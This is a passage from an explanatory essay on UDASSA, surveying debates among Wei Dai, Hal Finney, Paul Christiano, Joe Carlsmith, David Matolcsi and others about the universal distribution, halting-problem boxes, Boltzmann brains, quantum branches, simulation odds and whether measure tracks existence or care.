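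Moshe Looks, in a comment that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel forwarded to the list, pointed out that the halting problem is unsolvable only if programs can be of any length. A box that handles programs of up to S bits is computable, so the AI could believe in one of those. Dai replied that the AI would give such a box a probability of only about 2^−S. The box's answers are equivalent to the first S bits of Chaitin's Omega, the probability that a random program halts. No program much shorter than S bits can print those bits. As S grows, the AI's probability falls towards zero, while a person's would level off above zero. Even if tests had confirmed that the box worked for programs of up to S bits, the AI would give it only a 2^−100 chance, about one in 10^30, of also handling programs of S + 100 bits.

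Finney accepted that a genuine box has zero probability. He said that anyone who really believes in the universal distribution should conclude that the aliens are cheating, and that a world with a genuine box makes no more sense than a formula that is obviously both true and false. He thought evidence about the distribution should come more from mathematics and logic than from experience. His position is consistent, but it requires great confidence in a view that, he said, doesn't really rest on observation. He also noted that even Newton's theory of gravity, applied to point particles, would allow someone to build such a box.

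The next day, Finney listed Dai's box among the problems with the universal distribution and noticed another, that the distribution is itself uncomputable. If it governs what we experience, we already feel the effects of something uncomputable, which he had just argued at length was impossible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk and decision theory, offered a different defence in reply to Dai (2009), *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. He said that Solomonoff induction is meant to match or beat any computable way of reasoning about the universe, including computable reasoning about uncomputable things, and that it doesn't assume the universe itself is computable. If your own thinking is computable, whatever you conclude about the aliens' box is already in the mixture of hypotheses that the method uses.

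Dai agreed that a computable human couldn't beat the method at prediction, but he kept looking for exceptions. He imagined a being with uncomputable powers who chooses 1 whenever the universal predictor predicts 0, and 0 whenever it predicts 1. The rule "always predict 0" then gains a point on the predictor each time the predictor predicts 1 and never loses one, so its lead grows without limit. Yudkowsky answered that the test should score probabilities, not guesses. The predictor's probabilities would approach 50%, and it would fall behind any computable rule by only a finite amount. Sterkenburg gives the bound for a mixture of this kind. For example, a rule that starts with a weight of 2^−20 can never get more than 20 bits ahead, whatever the sequence.

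Dai conceded this for rules that give computable probabilities. But he pointed out that people can sometimes tell that a bet is worth taking when they can't calculate the odds, and he saw no reason to exclude such beliefs.

Yudkowsky's defence works well for prediction, but UDASSA also uses the distribution as an account of what exists, and a good forecasting record can't show that worlds with halting boxes have no weight. The defence does make Dai's warning about AI less worrying. A commenter on Dai's list of open problems suggested that the AI could learn a rule such as "when the box says a program runs forever, don't expect it to stop". The rule is computable, so the AI could come to rely on the box while still denying that the box was what the aliens claimed. In the list, Dai left open whether Solomonoff induction might be "good enough" in practice, even for an AI whose beliefs we would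 consider incorrect.

Bruno Marchal, another member of the mailing list, found the warning mysterious. He said that even Peano Arithmetic, a simple formal system for reasoning about whole numbers, can prove that uncomputable things exist. But proving that no program solves the halting problem is different from giving some probability to a box that solves it. The AI in the story could know the proof, and Finney had cited the same proof as a reason not to believe the aliens.

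### Descriptions in place of programs

One way to repair the universal distribution would be to base it on a stronger machine, with a built-in box that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs. Dai rejected this because programs that can use the box have a halting problem of their own, and the new distribution gives no weight to a device that solves it. A still stronger machine has the same problem with its own programs. Finney thought stopping at any particular level would be absurd, like accepting some sizes of infinity as real and dismissing the larger ones as mysticism.

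Dai had therefore tried to skip all the levels at once with what he called a "set theoretic universal measure". It replaces programs with descriptions in a formal set theory, a language in which mathematicians can define nearly everything they study. Each description of an object adds n^−l to the object's measure, where n is the number of symbols in the alphabet and l is the length of the description. With an alphabet of two symbols, a description 30 symbols long adds 2^−30, just as a 30-bit program does under the universal distribution. A description doesn't have to say how to produce the object. Set theory can define a box that solves the halting problem, so the box now has positive measure.

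But Dai soon thought of a device that this measure leaves out, one that can tell whether any statement of set theory is true. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently strong formal system can't define truth for its own statements. The device therefore has no description in the theory and gets no weight, so the original problem would return if aliens offered to sell us one. Dai would also have to choose which formal set theory to use, much as he would have to choose a machine. Finney wasn't sure the measure was well defined. A machine turns a program into an object mechanically, and he asked whether there was a similar way to turn a description into an object.

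By 2009 Dai had a more general argument, related to Berry's paradox about "the smallest possible integer not definable by a given number of words". It applies to any probability distribution P over objects that can be put in order. Dai used the number 1/3^^^3, which is extremely small but has a short name (the arrows are a notation for numbers far too large to write out). The phrase "the first object to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^3" describes an object in a few words. A distribution that favours short descriptions should therefore give that object a reasonable weight, but by definition P gives it almost none.

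Someone objected that this description doesn't allow you to compute the object. Dai answered that we can't rule out uncomputable physics that would let someone find the object and show it to us. Abram Demski, who had prompted the discussion, questioned whether probability should depend only on the length of descriptions. Dai then gave a version of his argument that drops this assumption. Given any distribution you can define in one language, he constructs a second that the first doesn't dominate, and defining the second takes a language at most one level richer. So the universal distribution dominates the computable distributions but not every distribution we can define, and any replacement will have a similar limit.

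### Measure as existence or as care

Failing to find the correct measure doesn't prove that there isn't one. Dai also argued that we have no use for one. A random draw needs objective odds, but the die game had persuaded him to stop relying on the draw and choose based on outcomes instead. The measure of an outcome can then express how much you care about it, which can vary from person to person. He still thought UDASSA could be a step towards a more general kind of rationality, though one that looked "very alien" and that perhaps none of us could practise.

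In a 2009 post, *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai compared four things that the weights on possible worlds could mean:

- Only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one. But it seems arbitrary which world gets to be real, and most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would have been very lucky.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one you are in. But before you observe anything you have no reason to favour any world, and the weights can't all be equal.
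- Worlds are real to different degrees, and the weights measure how real each one is. Some people call this quantity "reality fluid". But which worlds have more of it seems arbitrary, and we know nothing about what determines it.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much you care about each one. This also seems arbitrary, but perhaps people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

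Starting weights are supposed to represent total ignorance, but Dai could find no way to specify them without putting some information in. In a universal distribution, the weights contain information about which machine someone chose, and he asked where that information came from. Saying that evolution built it into our genes doesn't settle the question if evolution is a process of learning from evidence, because that process needs starting weights too.

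Dai leaned towards the care view because it tolerates arbitrariness best. Neither of his earlier objections has much force against it. Sterkenburg notes that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing weights for a mixture of hypotheses, so on this view the machine becomes part of what a person values. A person can also care about worlds that contain halting boxes. The drawback, as Dai said, is that this view adds another hard problem to the question of what to value, which may never have an answer.

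In a 2011 comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai asked whether Christiano meant the distribution as an objective measure of how much each observer-moment exists or as a measure of how much Christiano cared about it. Dai said he was still going back and forth between the two views himself. He suggested keeping the name UDASSA for the first and calling the second UDT-UMC, for updateless decision theory with a "universal measure of care".

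The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who examined UDASSA in 2021, was open to using the universal distribution in ordinary reasoning. But he complained that Finney and Christiano had added, with almost no argument, the very large claim that all mathematical objects exist in the same way. He also found it unclear whether the weight of an observer-moment was supposed to be an amount of reality, an amount of care, or just a brute fact about what to expect. He thought that if many people in one world have exactly the same experience, they are all equally real, regardless of the length of the program that picks each of them out.

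David Matolcsi wrote in 2026 that he couldn't see what it would mean for one world to exist more than another, or to have more "reality fluid". If your side of a room had a lot of it and the other side had very little, you wouldn't notice any difference as you walked across. At most you could infer that your present moment probably has a lot of it, but one data point doesn't tell you much.

A realist could answer that the contents of that moment are evidence. If simple worlds have more reality, we should expect to find simple laws, and we do. But Matolcsi thought we shouldn't assume that our own moment has a high weight. A person in a low-weight moment might make a decision that affects many high-weight ones, and we would want that person to choose well. Dai ignored the chooser's measure in the die game for a similar reason. Matolcsi added that even if reality fluid existed, he would still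 have to decide how much to care about each world, so he might as well choose the weights directly.

### What a subjective measure gives up

In the discussion of Dai's 2009 post, a commenter asked why, if the weights are up to us, he shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior that favours worlds where everything turns out as he wants. Dai replied that thinking something doesn't make it so. The right decision still depends on your preferences in a lawful way, and the commenter presumably cared about other worlds too. Dai suggested that if you wouldn't put all your money into lottery tickets after seeing proof that all possible worlds are real, you already care more about simple worlds.

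That may be true of nearly everyone, but it doesn't show that someone who bought the tickets would be making a mistake. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi (2026) describes a friend who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. Matolcsi doesn't want to treat this as a matter of taste, like preferring vanilla ice cream. The universal distribution can't settle the argument, because on some convoluted machine "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door" is a very short program. But if Matolcsi chose the weights directly, he would have even less to say to the friend. He suggested that someone could rank universes by how dramatic they are, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and he found this about as compelling as ranking them by simplicity.

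A measure of care also can't explain why we find ourselves in an orderly world. Finney counted simple physical laws among UDASSA's predictions, but caring more about simple worlds doesn't make you any more likely to live in one. The commenter who raised wishful thinking had tried wishing for things when he was younger, and its failure seemed to him to be evidence about the world he was in. Dai suggested that this impression might just be how it feels from the inside to care more about simpler worlds. That would describe the commenter's confidence in an orderly world, but it wouldn't give him a reason for it.

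If everyone is equally real, giving some people less weight because a longer program picks them out also looks like prejudice. Carlsmith compared it to caring less about people who aren't blond. Dai's version of the view doesn't require this. In 2011 he said that how much we care about an observer-moment could be related to its measure under the universal distribution without being equal to it. Human values are complicated, and he saw no reason why a measure of care should be as simple as possible. Someone who agrees can weigh worlds by program length without weighing the people inside them that way.

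## Should minds that are easier to locate count for more?

UDASSA needs unequal weights to handle infinitely many observers, even though it may look like prejudice to give people less weight because locating them takes a longer program.

### Boltzmann brains

A Boltzmann brain is a brain formed by the random motion of atoms. Cosmologists think the universe will probably end in a heat death, with its matter drifting without order. If that state lasts forever, atoms will very occasionally form a working brain, and this will happen infinitely often. Ordinary brains exist only in the finite period before the heat death. If every brain counts equally, you should therefore be sure that you are a Boltzmann brain.

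Matolcsi explains how UDASSA avoids this in *Infinite ethics and UDASSA*, which King and Ravid's wiki entry *UDASSA* dates to 28 May 2026. Most Boltzmann brains appear so late that just writing down the date takes an enormous number of bits. Suppose a locator gives the date t as a number of steps since the Big Bang. The number has to mark its own end, so a simple code for it takes about 2 log₂ t bits, which gives that moment a weight of about 1/t². If chance produces a copy of your brain once every T steps, the copies have a combined weight of about:

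1/T² + 1/(2T)² + 1/(3T)² + … ≈ 1.64/T²

T is extremely large because roughly 10^26 atoms have to fall into the right arrangement at once. The infinitely many copies therefore together have almost no weight, while your ordinary brain, which exists much earlier, has far more.

A commenter called Kaarel found a shortcut that Matolcsi had missed. A program can locate your ordinary brain first and then search the heat death for the first exact match. The search instruction is the same length however long the search takes. If it adds 20 bits, that Boltzmann copy has about a millionth of the ordinary brain's weight, far more than 1.64/T². Matolcsi accepted the correction and edited his post. He thought the paradox was still largely resolved, because you can do very little for your Boltzmann copies. Kaarel remained uneasy about relying on a constant, since some universal machines would favour the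 Boltzmann copy, and no later observation would correct this.

The finite total also helps with offers of astronomical rewards. In Matolcsi's version of Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for five dollars and promises to use magic powers to create 3^^^3 happy people. Matolcsi would rather spend the money on ice cream. All the weights add up to 1, and the moments in which he and people very like him enjoy their ice creams already have a not entirely negligible share of that total, so nothing the stranger does could be 3^^^3 times as good.

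### What the charge does to ordinary people

Carlsmith agreed in 2021 that unequal weights help with infinite populations, but he disliked their effect on small ones. Suppose God wakes you once in Room 1 and once in Room 2, erasing your memory in between. If the locator uses the room number, Room 2 takes one more digit to specify, because 2 is "10" in binary and 1 is just "1". On the machine Carlsmith used for illustration, each extra digit divides the weight by three, so on waking you should be 75% confident that you are in Room 1.

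Someone now offers you a bet that pays $30 if you are in Room 1 and costs you $70 if you are in Room 2. The expected value is 0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5, so you accept both times you wake and lose $40 overall. Carlsmith did not believe that he would walk out of Room 1 three times out of four. A committed defender can reply that the loss in Room 2 matters less because that waking has less measure, but few people in Room 2 would find this reassuring.

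Real locators probably wouldn't use room numbers, as Carlsmith acknowledged, but they would need some other way to specify a location. Rice's page *UDASSA* considers a universe with a natural starting point for coordinates, where people closer to that point have shorter locators. Your measure would then go up and down as you walked around a park, although you would feel no more or less real. Christiano accepted that the theory predicts such oddities. He doubted that living near a supermassive black hole would raise your measure much, since "supermassive black hole" is itself complicated to specify, but a landmark with a very short description would raise the measure of everyone near it.

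### Finding one quantum branch

Dai had an earlier objection to giving minds less weight when they are harder to locate. Finney described it in 2005 and credited it to him. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe splits at every quantum event into real branches with different results. A program that generates all the branches can be short because it doesn't have to specify which result occurs at each split. But an observer lives in one branch, and if that branch has gone through a million two-way splits, the locator needs a million bits just to specify it.

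A universe with a single history has no branches, so locating an observer in it requires no route. Its quantum events could get their results from a pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output looks like coin flips. If the generator takes 1,000 bits to specify, an observer in that universe has about 2^999,000 times the measure of one at the end of the million-bit route. UDASSA therefore seems to imply that a short program produces the apparent randomness of quantum events.

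Finney disliked what this implied. The many-worlds interpretation would probably be false, and he knew of no other that was truly coherent. Everything that seems accidental in human history, back to the race among the sperm cells, would follow from a short seed fixed before the Big Bang. He could keep the many-worlds interpretation by supposing that most branches somehow contain the same people, but he thought this might seem "absurd or bizarre".

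The comparison changes once you add up all the branches. A mailing-list message, *Re: on formally describable universes and measures*, does this with two programs. Program X contains our laws of physics and reads its random events directly from the rest of its input. Program Y contains the same laws but treats the rest of its input as a pseudorandom generator, which makes it slightly longer. Suppose that X has 1,000 bits, Y has 1,010, and the universe needs a million random bits:

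- One random history has a weight of 2^−1,001,000, but there are 2^1,000,000 of them, so their total is 2^−1,000.
- All the pseudorandom histories together have a total of at most 2^−1,010.

The random histories outweigh the pseudorandom ones by at least a thousand to one. A particular observer-moment also needs a shorter route than Finney feared. If your present experience depends on only 1,000 of the million splits, then 2^999,000 branches contain it, and together they contribute as much as a single branch with a 1,000-bit route. Short seeds could still give a few observer-moments extra measure, but there are too few of these seeds to produce more than a tiny fraction of the possible observer-moments.

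*Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* restates the objection as a prediction. After a million fair flips of a quantum coin, it argues, the universal distribution should make 1,000 heads in a row more likely than a random-looking sequence, but real quantum coins show no such bias. The argument is right about any one random-looking sequence. Suppose the instruction "switch to heads after a million flips" adds 20 bits. The chance of 1,000 heads is then about one in a million, versus about 2^−1,000 for a particular random-looking sequence. But nearly all of the 2^1,000 possible sequences look random, and together they have almost all the probability, so an experimenter should still expect the coin to look fair.

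*Born rule or universal prior?* makes an argument similar to Dai's objection, but its author later added a note saying that a comment by Dai explained why the argument was wrong. The author reopened the matter some years later but conceded again, having wrongly pictured the universal distribution as a mixture of programs that each print one infinite sequence.

Matolcsi gives the same reply in terms of probability distributions. On his preferred version of UDASSA, a short program has to describe only the distribution your observations come from. "A random branch, chosen by the usual quantum rule" is a short description, even though most individual branches have very long ones. The same goes for a physical constant with endless, patternless digits. Matolcsi presented this as an improvement on the original theory, but a commenter on *Born rule or universal prior?* said the two definitions are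 equivalent, which would mean the original theory never had the fault.

With broad distributions, though, some Boltzmann brains count again. A uniform draw from the first 3^^^3 years of the universe has a short description and would pick out a great many of them. Matolcsi answers that nearly all Boltzmann brains experience noise, so seeing an orderly world is overwhelming evidence that you aren't one.

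The reply rebuts the charge that UDASSA favours secretly simple randomness, but it doesn't explain why probabilities are the squares of the amplitudes, a rule Christiano had hoped to derive. Nine days after his first post, he said only that he suspected it was simpler for a locator to choose branches by squared amplitude than by plain amplitude, partly because plain amplitudes can add up to infinity in an infinite universe. He concluded that the squared-amplitude rule is no more or less mysterious than the other laws of physics.

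### Recordings and thick computers

In 1999, Dai described a recorder, a computer that only saves another computer's states. On the string measure, this recorder seems to add to the measure of the mind it copies. A backup disk that nobody runs would also add to the measure of the moment stored on it.

Rice considers a thought experiment about encryption that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson attributes to his former student Andy Drucker. Someone runs an encrypted simulation of your brain, using a method that lets a computer process data without decrypting it, and hides the only key in another galaxy. Rice thinks UDASSA still gives the simulated mind some measure, because a program can find the key and use it to decrypt the simulation. But the program has to locate both the computer and the key, so moving the key to a more obscure place could reduce the mind's measure without changing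 anything in the computer.

Christiano saw an advantage in measuring minds this way. He imagined a computer two atoms thick that runs a simulation of you. Someone could split it into two computers, each one atom thick and running the same simulation. If the split creates an extra mind, it is hard to say when, because the layers might work independently before they separate or stay synchronised afterwards. Christiano preferred to say that the thick computer had counted double all along. A locator can point to either layer, so two equally short programs find the mind both before and after the split.

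Dai objected with a thought experiment in which you discover that you are living on the two-atom computer. Its keeper offers either to move you to a one-atom computer or to toss a coin to decide whether to shut you down. Either option halves your expected measure, so the two are equally bad under UDASSA. Dai asked whether Christiano would "really be indifferent". Most people surely wouldn't be, since they would never notice the move, but the coin toss might end their lives.

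A commenter on Christiano's post replied that a locator can find the computer at an early date and then track it, instead of listing its coordinates. If the computer later loses a layer, the tracking program needs almost no change. If the computer splits in two, the program needs one more bit to specify which half to follow, so each half gets half the measure.

| Case | Locator lists coordinates | Locator tracks the computer |
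|---|---|---|
| A two-atom computer loses a layer | Measure halves | Measure hardly changes |
| A two-atom computer splits in two | Total stays the same | Total stays the same |
| One computer was always two atoms thick, another always one | Thick one counts double | Thick one may still count double |

This answers Dai's test if the program can follow you through the move. It doesn't entirely remove the thickness effect, because the program has to find the computer before tracking it, and a thicker computer offers more places to start. It also undermines the idea that making copies adds measure. If the program tracks a mind through the copying, the copies divide the original's measure between them, as in the second defence of UDASSA in the die game.

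Carlsmith asked why the shortest locator should pick out atoms rather than computers or causal structures. The answer depends partly on the universal machine, and nobody has shown which kind of locator is shortest on any natural one. Until someone does, we can't use UDASSA to work out which offer the person on the thick computer should take.

### Are you in a simulation?

According to the simulation argument, future civilisations could run so many simulations of their ancestors that simulated people would vastly outnumber the originals. Someone with your experiences would then almost certainly be in a simulation. The argument assumes that each simulated mind counts as much as an ordinary one. On UDASSA, if there are N simulated versions of you, each with a locator d bits longer than your ordinary locator, the odds that you are simulated are:

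N × 2^−d to 1

With a billion simulations, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour if there are 20 extra bits, and about 1,000 to 1 against if there are 40. If d grows with the number of simulations, because the locator has to specify which one, adding more simulations may make no difference.

Jacob Falkovich, a blogger who defended UDASSA in 2023, thought it showed that we are almost certainly not simulated. He argued that a program can read an experience directly off an ordinary brain, but must first decode a computer's activity into a brain to read a simulated one. If that decoding adds a kilobyte to the program, it divides the experience's measure by 2^8,000, and uploading your mind to a computer would be close to death. But a computer already stores its states as digits, while a program that reads a living brain has to identify which features of the tissue matter. The simulated mind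 might therefore be easier to read. In that case d would be negative, and even a single simulation would count for more than you.

Matolcsi thinks the answer matters little for what you should do. Even if most versions of you are simulated, he expects much of your influence to come from the version that isn't, because its actions could affect the whole future of a real civilisation. He calls this a reverse Pascal's wager, in which the gods almost certainly exist, but you should act as if they didn't because the stakes are much higher if they don't. He also thinks the simulated versions should do much the same things, since the simulators may be deciding which civilisations are worth bargaining with. None of this requires knowing the odds of being simulated. Like Dai in the die game, Matolcsi looks at what the choice affects, and so gives up the question UDASSA was supposed to answer.

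### Making yourself easier to find

If measure depends on location, people can try to increase it. Matolcsi's post gives two examples, which he credits to a comment by Ryan and Vivek, not to Dai.

In the first, humanity discovers that it shares the universe with a huge number of alien civilisations. If there are a trillion of them, picking out ours takes about 40 bits. But if we build a golden obelisk larger than any other, a program can find us by searching for "the civilisation with the biggest obelisk". If that description takes 25 bits, our measure rises by a factor of 2^15, or about 33,000. A party held around the obelisk would then count for far more than any we had held before.

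The aliens have the same incentive, so they build bigger obelisks. Matolcsi thinks the race might do some good at first, by moving measure from lifeless rock to inhabited planets, but that it would soon become a contest over a fixed total of measure. Agreements between civilisations could slow it down, though he expects some civilisations would break them. The obelisk is a joke, and he thinks a real race would more likely involve enormous calculations with very short descriptions. He finds it strange that anyone could make themselves more real by building something large.

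The second example also draws on Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Suppose our universe has simple laws but will eventually run out of usable energy. Mathematicians design a world where people can live forever, and volunteers add scans of their brains to the program that describes it. Nobody can run the program, since it never finishes, and it is so long that the world it describes has almost no measure. The volunteers therefore put up printed copies of it across the galaxies. A much shorter program can then produce the same world by generating our universe, finding the most common text in it and running that text, so the world now has a substantial measure.

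Matolcsi calls this very silly and notes that Kaarel's shortcut to the Boltzmann brain is a similar trick. In both cases, a program uses one thing in the world to find another that would otherwise take far more bits to specify. Using distributions instead of single outcomes doesn't help, because moments with short descriptions still get far more weight than their neighbours.

A commenter asked whether the "speed prior" would fix the problem. This weighting, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, also penalises programs for taking a long time to run. Matolcsi doubted it would help, because on his reading the penalty is only the logarithm of the running time. Aliens who lived when the universe was about half its present age would therefore have an advantage of one bit over us, which we could easily overcome with a bigger obelisk. The speed prior would also bring back the quantum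 problem, because under it the pseudorandom histories outweigh the random ones, according to the message that compared programs X and Y.

Matolcsi's own solution is to treat the weights as a measure of how much he cares. He can then decline to care more about a world just because someone has printed its program everywhere, even if he can't state a precise rule for which descriptions to ignore. Dai's measure of care also allows such exceptions. Someone who thinks the universal distribution measures how much things exist can't make them, and has to accept that the obelisk and the posters increase the weights.
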